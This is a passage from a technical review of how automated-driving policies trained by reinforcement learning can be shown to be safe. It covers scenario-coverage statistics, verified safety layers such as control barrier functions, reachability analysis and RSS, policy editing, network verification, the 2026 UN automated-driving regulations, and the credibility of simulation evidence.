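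The estimate also depends on how the assessor defines the classes. If the only classes are "motorway" and "elsewhere", both appear thousands of times and the estimate is zero. If every exact combination of gap, speed and braking is its own class, no two records match and the estimate is 100%. Neither figure is evidence about the policy. If "cut-in" is a single class, the estimate leaves out cut-ins on wet roads because the class is already in the data.

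*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from classes with no data to classes with too little. This is closer to what an assessor needs, since three recorded cut-ins on wet roads are hardly better than none. The method still can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones unless the class definitions include that difference.

The records must also come from the right source. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast software users with a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to software to find faults. When the records come from a fuzzer, s/n estimates what the fuzzer might still find. Likewise, when they come from a traffic simulator, s/n estimates what that simulator might still produce. If the simulator can't produce rain, s/n will fall towards zero without any rain in the data.

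The classes in the original work are defects, and an assessor could apply the same method to driving by sorting crashes by cause. If 10,000 random drives contained three causes that appeared once each, the estimated chance of a crash from a new cause in the next drive would be 0.03%. This estimate comes closer to measuring θ than a count of traffic classes does, but it applies only to the version of the driving system that produced those crashes.

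### When is a list of classes complete?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) try to set a rule for when to stop searching for new classes. They add one hypothetical undiscovered class, with a chosen frequency, to the known ones and simulate how many records it takes to see every class at least once with 95% probability. If the developer has collected that many records without finding a new class, the list of classes counts as complete.

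For three of the four example distributions, a hypothetical new class with a frequency of one in 1,000 required about 3,000 records, and one with a frequency of one in 10,000 required about 30,000, which matches the 3/ε rule. The fourth distribution already contained classes as rare as one in 10,000, so it required about 46,000 records even when the new class had a frequency of one in 1,000.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to highD. They used a neural network to sort the recordings into 64, 128 or 253 classes. The table gives the number of records the rule then required:

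| Number of classes | New class: 1 in 1,000 | New class: 1 in 10,000 | New class: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues had about 14,000 records, so at a frequency of one in 1,000 their data were complete with 64 classes and far from complete with 128. Dividing the same traffic more finely creates rare classes that take longer to find. The figure of 29,986 is about what the 3/ε rule gives for a class seen once in the 9,841 records used for training. They found no reliable way to choose the number of classes. They had also balanced the data to make lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally common, so the class frequencies are not those of real motorway traffic.

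A more basic limit of the rule is that it covers only one hypothetical class at a time. A thousand unknown classes, each with a frequency of one in a million, would together make up 0.1% of driving, yet a search that would probably find any class above one in 10,000 could miss nearly all of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have such a long tail, finding enough of them may cost more than a developer can afford. The rule also assumes independent records from the whole ODD. Hauer and colleagues give the example of recordings from a single straight 10 km stretch of motorway, which would not meet this assumption however many there were.

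### Random tests or chosen ones?

Testing also allows a developer to find failures and repair them. Scenario-based testing is often thought to do this better than driving random miles, because it concentrates on difficult situations. Zhao and colleagues show that this isn't always true. They consider a policy with one failure region of probability q in real driving, and assume that a single failed test leads to a complete repair. Random testing misses the region in t tests with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability afterwards is

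q(1 − q)ᵗ

If each targeted test finds the region with probability d, the expected failure probability after t tests is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Targeted testing is therefore better only if d is greater than q.

With q = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 tests, random testing leaves about 90% of the expected risk. Targeted tests with a detection rate d of 10⁻³ leave less than 0.01%. But if the engineers have guessed wrongly about where the policy fails and d is only 10⁻⁶, 99% of the risk remains. The engineers don't know d beforehand, because it depends on a failure they haven't found.

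Spreading tests evenly over the classes, as a coverage target encourages, can help or hurt in the same way. Suppose there are 100 classes with 100 tests each, and the failure region lies within one of them. If that class makes up 0.1% of driving, the policy fails in 1% of its scenarios, and the 100 tests leave about 37% of the expected risk. If it makes up 20% of driving, the policy fails in only one in 20,000 of its scenarios, and 99.5% of the risk remains. Random testing leaves about 90% in both cases, because it gives the common class 2,000 tests instead of 100. In general, even spreading is better when the class with the failure is rarer than the average class. (Zhao and colleagues' last sentence on this example has the result the wrong way round, but their inequalities are correct.)

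The number of failures found is a poor measure of success for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure once every 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing hundreds of these may reduce risk less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Their model assumes that a repair removes the whole failure region and creates no new one. This may be reasonable for correcting a line of code but not for retraining a neural network, so the comparison shows only which method is more likely to find a failure.

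A developer also cannot simply reuse the old tests when the policy changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a tight gap and gets too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version might not change lanes there, so the same test would no longer examine its lane changes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases. A database can therefore keep its 100% coverage while its tests become less relevant to the current policy.

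### Using coverage to find gaps

Coverage is more convincing as a way to decide what to test next. Schallau and colleagues' tree produced a figure of 26% and a list of feature pairs that never occurred together, such as overtaking and a red light, or a stop sign and heavy traffic. Overtaking appeared in only 0.25% of the stretches on multi-lane roads, which explains several of the gaps. A developer can respond by adding more overtaking to the simulations, whereas a crash rate from the same drives would not have revealed these gaps.

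*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) identifies which kinds of traffic conflict are under-represented in real driving, using a list of about 95 kinds from an American study of human drivers. People label a small set of video clips, a vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a smaller network learns to predict those labels from the car's own sensor data. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results, and they are hardest to correct for conflicts with few examples.

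Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, prioritizes the coverage gaps that could do the most harm. His protocol ranks situations such as small pedestrians or night scenes by severity, plausibility in the ODD, difficulty for the system, and how much a good average might hide a weakness. The developer then publishes the remaining gaps alongside the test results. Publishing the gaps is more honest than reporting a single coverage percentage, and it doesn't require anyone to claim that the list is complete.

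A developer still can't tell from this when the risk is low enough to stop. Zhao and colleagues object that even 100% coverage leaves the residual risk unknown, and that the division of continuous parameters into ranges is arbitrary. Under the standard ISO 21448, the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario should be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard sets no number for this and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

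*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a stopping rule. It weights tests by how often their conditions occur and continues testing until the confidence interval for every class is narrow enough. How much risk the tests can rule out depends on the width chosen. If the interval may extend one percentage point either side of its centre, about 190 equally weighted tests per class without a failure are enough at 95% confidence, but the policy could still fail in up to 2% of cases in each class.

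### When frequency-weighted coverage can support a bound

An assessor can answer Zhao and colleagues' objection by stopping testing only when Σ Opᵢuᵢ, plus an upper bound on the share of unrecorded classes, falls below the acceptable failure probability. This requires classes that don't overlap and class frequencies measured in real driving, with an allowance for sampling error. Within each class, test scenarios must occur at their natural frequencies or be weighted to match them. Otherwise a class tested mostly on easy cut-ins could pass even if the policy fails on difficult ones. All the bounds must also hold simultaneously at the stated confidence level, and for one fixed version of the policy.

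The frequencies are the hardest part to keep up to date. *CUBICS* (2026), which adds up risk over classes in this way, lists changing frequencies and unknown scenarios among the problems that existing methods handle poorly. New roads and roadworks change the traffic. The driving policy can change it too, as the closer cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars suggest.

This approach has one advantage over counting clean miles. The record of which scenarios occur, and how often, stays valid after the developer retrains the policy, provided the new version doesn't change how other drivers behave. The developer only has to repeat the tests within each scenario class. Ordinary cars and drones can also collect the record before the automated car is ready.

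The amount of data required is still large. An assessor needs about three million independent records without an example of an unrecorded class to show that even that one class has a frequency below one in a million, and more to bound the combined frequency of all such classes. Without that data, the assessor has to count the highest combined frequency these classes could have towards the risk, unless there is separate evidence that the car also behaves safely in situations nobody has recorded.

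## Can a verified safety layer supply the guarantee?

A developer who can't rule out rare failures of a learned policy can try to stop them from causing harm. A safety layer checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a safety rule. If the layer is provably correct, the policy needs no certificate, even if its training missed some dangerous scenarios. The 2016 proposal to move hard safety rules out of the learned part of the system uses the same idea.

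Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, explains why verifying a safety layer is easier than verifying the policy itself. Verifying a policy in advance would mean listing every traffic situation the car could meet, checking the policy in all of them, and repeating the work after each update. A safety layer checks only the current situation while the car is driving. Its proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after retraining, unlike a count of clean tests. Soft limits in training make a policy safe only on average.

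### Correcting one action at a time

Researchers also call a safety layer a shield. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) explains that some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. This suits a policy that chooses from a short list of options, such as "change lanes" or "slow down". If the policy can output any steering and acceleration, letting it choose and then correcting the choice is more practical.

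Wang's layer makes these corrections with control barrier functions. Such a function, h, marks out safe states in the same way as a barrier certificate, with values of zero or more, but it also limits what the car may do next. The layer permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. If h is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero and may not fall at all, so the car can't leave.

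Suppose the automated vehicle travels at speed v behind a car at speed w, and both can brake at a. A suitable function is h = gap − (v² − w²)/2a. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the condition becomes

own acceleration ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

If the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 27 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² and γ = 3 (Wang's default inside the safe set), it must brake at 0.55 m/s² or more at a gap of 20 m. The minimum rises to 4.55 m/s² at 15 m and to the full 8 m/s² at 10.7 m, where h reaches zero. The layer picks the permitted action closest to the policy's own, so it changes nothing if the policy already brakes hard enough.

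An illegal cut-in can make h negative immediately, and there may then be no action that satisfies every constraint. In that case, Wang's layer relaxes the constraints, starting with the distance to the car behind. It brings the car back to the safe set as quickly as it can, but the guarantee doesn't apply until the car gets there.

### Always keeping a way out

Set-based reachability analysis looks further ahead. The layer in Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* plans two seconds of driving and replans every 0.4 seconds, in four steps:

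1. It calculates every position that each other vehicle could occupy during those two seconds, given limits on acceleration and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing.
2. It finds the states at the end of the two seconds from which the automated vehicle could stay safe indefinitely, because it could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.
3. It calculates everywhere the automated vehicle could drive, removes all positions that another vehicle might occupy, and keeps the routes that end in one of the safe states.
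4. Within these routes, it picks the trajectory closest to the one the policy proposed.

The car therefore always has a checked trajectory to fall back on. If a new check finds none, the car continues along the previous one. If that trajectory ends, an emergency planner brakes or accelerates as hard as possible.

Wang and Althoff call the result legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accidents as long as others obey traffic law. The prediction leaves out illegal motions, such as cutting in without leaving a safe distance. Once the program detects a violation, it stops assuming that the offending driver will keep a safe distance, but by then the gap may already be too short.

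To test the layer, Wang and Althoff replaced the policy's actions with random ones in 2,816 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings. The automated vehicle never caused a crash, but 11.5% of the runs ended in collisions that they attributed to other vehicles. Since the recorded cars couldn't react to the automated one, some of these crashes probably wouldn't happen on a real road. In another 16.5% of scenarios, the layer found no safe trajectory from the starting position and speed, even though these came from a real driver on a German motorway. The layer's calculations are conservative, so a safe trajectory may have existed. Wang and Althoff removed these scenarios before training a policy, so the finding that the policy caused no collisions in training doesn't cover what may be the most dangerous starts.

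### Safety and efficiency in one study

Wang's 2022 study measured safety and efficiency. Wang trained policies with PPO on 70% of 3,000 highD scenarios, each 40 seconds long, then tested them on the remaining scenarios and in the traffic simulator SUMO, where other cars react to the automated one. One policy also received a penalty during training whenever the safety layer corrected it.

| Training and test | highD: collisions | highD: goal reached | SUMO: collisions | SUMO: goal reached |
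|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3.07% | 83.36% | 0.89% | 88.01% |
| Layer | 0% | 93.22% | 0% | 68.78% |
| Layer and penalty | 0% | 88.11% | 0% | 82.42% |
| Layer in training only | 29.27% | 47.74% | 4.49% | 35.33% |
| Layer in training only, with penalty | 4.33% | 89.95% | 0.77% | 81.75% |

The layer eliminated collisions in both tests, but about 900 highD scenarios without a collision can only bound the collision rate statistically at 0.33%. Any stronger claim depends on the proof. With the layer, the car reached its goal more often on highD but much less often in SUMO, where the penalty for corrections recovered most of the loss.

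Removing the layer after training raised the highD collision rate to 29%, nearly ten times that of the policy trained without it. The policy had not learned to avoid dangerous situations because it had never experienced one in training. Anyone who installs such a policy depends entirely on the layer. The penalty is an easy precaution, and it reduced the collision rate without the layer to 4.33%.

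Wang's proof also relies on the generous assumption that the automated vehicle reacts instantly and can brake as hard as the car ahead. Under this assumption, the safe distance is zero when both cars travel at the same speed.

### The safe gap at 30 m/s

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a stricter standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. An RSS rule combines a condition, such as a minimum distance, with a proper response for when the condition no longer holds. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane as

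d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at its maximum, B.

Suppose a car cuts in on a motorway and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The automated vehicle responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The other car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe gap is

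15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79.1 m

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that this distance, together with the proper response, prevents a collision. But the proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in 7.6 m ahead. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS classes a situation as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too small, so the danger begins while the other car is still moving across. The automated vehicle then has to brake until the gap is safe again, and it may crash first.

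Under RSS, the other driver is to blame in that case. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares a collision caused by a reckless cut-in to one caused by a comet, because the automated vehicle is responsible for neither. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that RSS guarantees no collisions only if everyone follows its rules. If an assessor counts every crash as a failure, a proof that the automated vehicle is never to blame doesn't provide a bound on θ.

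The proof also fails if its assumed numbers are wrong. If the other car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 90.4 m, and an automated vehicle following at 79.1 m could, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). The automated vehicle may well avoid the crash, since it needs a gap of only about 50 m if it brakes at 6 m/s², but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

### Rare events as broken assumptions

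If the layer is correct, the system can fail only in scenarios where at least one of the layer's assumptions is false. Therefore

θ ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

A safety layer shifts the question from how often the policy fails to how often the layer's assumptions fail. By the 3/ε rule, showing that fewer than one scenario in 100,000 breaks an assumption takes about 300,000 randomly drawn scenarios without a breach. The layer still helps because evidence about how hard other drivers brake, like a record of scenario frequencies, remains largely valid after the policy is retrained. But someone must first list the assumptions and find a way to observe each one, which raises the problem of scenario coverage again.

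Breaches of distance rules are common. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers violated Germany's safe-distance rule by around 10% on average. In the live-traffic trials of *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), some lane changes began with less than UN Regulation 171's critical distance to the car in the target lane. A proof that assumes lawful cut-ins would therefore exclude some everyday traffic as well as rare emergencies.

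Sensor errors can break the assumptions too, because a safety layer can't keep its distance from a car that the sensors have missed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps track of the vehicle through a few missed detections but loses it after nine in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Successive camera images show the same vehicle in the same light, so if glare hides it in one image, it probably hides it in the next, and the crash could be almost as likely as the glare. If each detection instead failed independently 10% of the time, the probability of 14 consecutive misses would be only 10⁻¹⁴.

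*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that few safety guarantees state what they assume about perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states that assumption in a contract, which lists the possible true states for each sensor reading. The system acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If the sensors report a gap of 20 m and the contract allows an error of 2 m, the system plans for 18 m. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe, provided the sensors conform to the contract.

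A contract about measurement errors doesn't cover a car that the sensors miss entirely. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction for barrier functions, which can allow for errors in the measured state but not for missed objects. Its own guarantee for missed objects is a high-probability bound, so it again depends on statistics.

### Editing the policy

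Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, intervene only if the original policy would eventually crash but the car can still be saved. They define two sets of states. The feasible set contains all states from which the original policy stays safe forever. The recoverable set contains the states outside it from which some correction can bring the car safely back. The edited policy is

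π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π is the original policy, which stays unchanged, and δ is a learned correction. The gate g is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set.

To find the feasible set, the program starts with all states that are safe now. It removes every state from which the policy's next action leads to an unsafe or already removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states left form the feasible set. Every other state gets a score of βᵀ, where β is below 1 and T is the smallest number of steps needed to return safely to the feasible set, or a score of zero if no such return is possible.

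Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof is sound, but it requires that both sets be exact and that the current state and action fully determine the next state. It also doesn't establish how often disturbances are recoverable. The theorem by definition excludes cases where another car cuts in so close that no correction can prevent a crash.

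In practice, neural networks estimate both sets. The program runs the original policy for a limited time and labels every state in a drive as feasible if the drive ends without a failure. If the drive fails, the program labels every state before the failure as infeasible. The gate opens if the estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and the estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and closes once the estimated feasibility exceeds 0.9.

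In one recorded scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle that entered from the side. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. It accelerated the car from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and cleared the other vehicle by 53 cm. This counts as a success because the only criterion is whether the car collides or leaves the road.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, including many unusual or hazardous ones. They compared it with retraining the whole network by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

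| Number of scenarios | Original policy | Edited policy | Fully retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally unsafe and still unsafe | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Originally safe but now unsafe | 0 | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The abstract's "48% reduction in safety incidents" refers to the 117 repaired scenarios out of 244. The 13 new failures lower the net reduction to about 43%, which is still a large improvement. The comparison with full retraining is strong evidence for leaving the original policy unchanged where it works.

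The 13 new failures also show how far the networks are from the exact sets in the theorem. With exact sets, the gate would never open in a scenario that the original policy completes safely, because every state it visits would be feasible. In the experiment, the gate opened in 5.8% of those scenarios, or about 85. The edited policy acts identically to the original while the gate is closed, so the 13 failures presumably all came from these 85.

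The 127 unrepaired scenarios are harder to interpret. Some may have been unrecoverable, which the theorem allows, but in others the networks may have missed a possible recovery. A safety claim for the edited policy would therefore have to rest on test results, but these scenarios don't follow the operational distribution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls for the same caution. It learns an approximate safe set from data and uses it as a cost in training, which can improve a policy but doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

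### Verifying the network itself

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies the trained policy directly, without a safety layer. The policy is a neural network that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. There are infinitely many states, so the method groups similar ones into regions (abstraction). For each region, it calculates the lowest and highest probability of each action and where each action could lead.

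The result is a finite model with a range of probabilities for each transition. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chances of events in such models, then finds the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The true probability can't be higher. If the ranges are too wide to give a useful bound, the program splits the regions and tries again.

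In Bacci and Parker's driving example, a car follows another that travels at a constant 28 m/s. The policy can only speed up or slow down by 1 m/s², and its network has two hidden layers of 64 units. With a three-hour limit, they could typically look no more than seven time steps ahead. The best bound on the failure probability was 3.1%, which took 152 minutes to compute. Coarser settings took 29 minutes but gave a bound of 62%.

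Unlike a bound from random tests, the 3.1% applies to every permitted starting state, including the worst, but it covers only those seven steps. The example permits a car to start 3 m behind and 4 m/s faster. Braking at 1 m/s², that car would need a gap of 8 m to match the front car's speed, so it will crash after the seven steps. Allowing the front car to brake or adding a second lane would make the model even larger, and each retrained network needs a new calculation. The method can't currently handle a policy that drives from camera images.

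### Caution and realism

The usual objection to safety layers is that they make a car too cautious. Krasowski warns that under a loose definition of safety, the only action a program can verify at a junction may be standing still. The 79 m gap at 30 m/s is 2.6 seconds of driving and leaves plenty of room for other cars to cut in, which makes the automated vehicle brake again. A safety layer can also substantially reduce how often the car reaches its goal, which fell from 88% to 69% in SUMO.

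One reply is Wang's penalty for corrections, which raised that figure to 82%. Another, from Wang and Althoff, is to predict other cars more precisely. Traffic rules exclude many physically possible motions, so assuming that other drivers follow them leaves the automated vehicle more room. However, each rule used this way adds an assumption that a driver can break.

Critics also object that the vehicle models are unrealistic. Wang and Althoff's experiments let the automated vehicle brake at up to 11.5 m/s², more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 17 m more to stop than one that brakes at 11.5 m/s². Wang and Althoff recommend checking the model against recordings from the real vehicle, to make sure the model includes everything the vehicle might do. This works well for the conditions in the recordings, but recordings from dry roads can't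 show how the car brakes on wet ones.

An engineer can always choose more pessimistic assumptions. Raising the assumed braking of other cars from 8 to 10 m/s² makes the proof apply more often, but it adds 11 m to the following distance at 30 m/s, which gives other cars even more room to cut in.

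## What do regulators accept, and when does simulated evidence count?

Regulators must decide which automated cars may use public roads, although nobody can yet measure or rule out the rarest failures of a learned policy. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum adopted global rules built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer writes it, an assessor reviews it, and some of the evidence may come from a simulator.

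### Two regulations and their legal force

The forum adopted two texts because its members approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's type-approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. This is later than UN News expected in June, when it reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

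The global technical regulation has no direct legal force within a country. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give notice of the reason if it decides it can't. China's representative told the drafters that her country's version would have additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that summarises the forum's working papers.

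### What the manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and present the results in the safety case. After release, it must monitor its cars and report on their performance, and each car must carry a data recorder.

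The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. In the forum's draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they determine and apply it. This requirement alone therefore does not give assessors a failure probability to test.

The drafters chose this approach deliberately. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the texts set no single performance threshold.

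Under Regulation 185 a type-approval authority reviews the safety case, and under the global technical regulation a designated assessor does, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let the assessor choose these tests based on the claims in the safety case and run them in a simulator, under conditions inside or outside the ODD. Such tests can expose a careless claim, but measuring rare failures would take thousands of them. A policy that failed 1% of the tests would still pass 30 in a row about 74% of the time.

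### Critical situations and coverage

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the requirements for scenarios. The manufacturer must describe how it finds and generates them, and show that they include "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations". A situation is critical if the car has to act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe, as in a close cut-in. In a failure situation, a fault such as a broken sensor leaves the system unable to drive properly.

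The safety case also has to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The assessor then judges whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims.

An assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage, but the paragraphs Foretellix quotes set no coverage threshold, and they count road tests towards coverage. Foretellix goes further than those paragraphs when it describes reasonable coverage as a pass/fail criterion and says that miles driven are not evidence.

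The European Commission's proposals for the guidance would not set a threshold either. The Commission suggests judging coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and compliance with traffic rules, but acknowledges in a footnote that none of these is robust evidence of coverage on its own. In its explanation of how manufacturers select scenarios, it removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead justify the number of scenarios in their own way. For trials with human participants, however, another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to support their sample size with calculations.

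### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A manufacturer can organise its search for dangerous scenarios with the standard ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests confirm that the system copes | Engineers change the system or narrow the ODD, then test again |
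| Unknown | No harm results, but nobody has evidence of this | Engineers search for these scenarios, and each one they find becomes known |

Suppose a policy copes with a cut-in at 5 m but brakes too late at 6 m. Engineers know to consider cut-ins, but this particular failure belongs in the unknown hazardous group until a test reveals it. It then becomes a known hazard, and once the policy is successfully fixed, the scenario is known and not hazardous. Engineers can count the known hazards and work through them, but they can only estimate the risk that remains in the unknown group.

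The standard sets no number for that risk, so the developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable rate of harm, and uses it to derive a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without an incident.

Two manufacturers could therefore both meet their own coverage targets with very different amounts of evidence. If one has 300 clean simulated runs in every scenario class and the other has 30,000, the upper bound on the failure rate within a class is 1% for the first and 0.01% for the second, at 95% confidence. The assessor has to decide which bound is sufficient, whether the classes are fine enough, and how much risk to allow for scenarios that nobody has recorded.

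The finished guidance may help with these decisions, but the forum does not plan to adopt it until March 2027, when Regulation 185 may already be in force. The United Kingdom has also found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement.

### Retrained policies

The UN rules do not appear to treat reinforcement learning separately. The mandate for the next phase of drafting requires any new provisions to be technology-neutral. In October 2026, however, Japan proposed that the drafters consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

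A policy trained by reinforcement learning can have the same problems even if separate software detects the other vehicles and gives the policy their positions. A rule for end-to-end systems would not cover that policy.

Guidance proposed by the engineering body SAE would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the driving system during road or confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. Engineers usually try to correct a neural network by training it further, and they may be able to show only that the new version passes the test that the old one failed.

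A UN working document on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists reinforcement learning as a type of AI and classes every retrained system as a new version. The manufacturer must validate the new version and have it reassessed before sending it to cars. Draft UN guidance from 2023, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, was slightly less strict and recommended new certification when an AI update significantly changes a certified function.

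In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested regulating how companies develop AI, including their data, training, testing and control of changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Repairs would reach the road sooner, but a careful process can still produce a bad version. In Guan and Li's trial, for example, full retraining on unsafe scenarios made 593 previously safe scenarios unsafe. The assessor would therefore need test results for the new version as well as a description of the process.

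### Errors that more simulated runs can't remove

The UN rules require simulators and other test environments to meet credibility criteria. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles also provide for criteria to assess simulation results, and UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance has an annex on the subject. Both are available on EUR-Lex. To judge credibility, an assessor needs to know which conditions the simulator can represent and how closely its results match measurements from real cars.

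Write θ_sim for the policy's true failure probability in the simulator, θ_road for its failure probability on the road, and θ̂ for the estimate from n simulated runs. The error in the estimate has two parts:

θ̂ − θ_road = (θ̂ − θ_sim) + (θ_sim − θ_road)

The error in an estimate from simulation combines sampling error, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, with the simulator's bias, which doesn't depend on n. Targeted sampling inside the simulator reduces only the sampling error.

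The earlier cut-in with a gap of 7.6 m shows how a simulator can be biased. If the automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the other car can brake at up to about 3.8 m/s² without a collision. On a wet road, the automated vehicle might manage only 4 m/s², which lowers the limit to about 2.5 m/s². A simulator that always models a dry road will count every cut-in with braking between these two limits as safe. More runs would not correct this error, but a single braking test on a wet track could reveal it.

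### Seventeen near misses on the road

In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a way to compare simulated risk with road risk. In their constructed example, a system has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require a probability of at least 0.95 that the two true rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

The observed rates differ by 0.0115. Both contain sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is

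√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution centred on 0.0115 with this standard deviation has about 83% of its area between −0.02 and 0.02. The probability of agreement is about 0.83, below the required 0.95.

More simulation would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the road sample. Even with unlimited simulated runs at the same near-miss rate, the probability would rise only to about 0.85. Reaching 0.95 with the original 2,000 simulated runs would take about 2,100 road scenarios, if the rates stayed the same.

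A simulator that passed could still be badly biased. If the true rates were 3.4% on the road and 1.5% in simulation, they would differ by less than 0.02, but the simulator would miss more than half of the risk. An assessor who cares about underestimates could set a smaller tolerance for them.

The result also applies only to the version of the policy in the comparison. A retrained policy may follow other cars more closely or change lanes more often, and the simulator may be less accurate in those situations. Training in the simulator can make this worse, because the policy may learn to rely on the simulator's errors, such as other drivers always making room.

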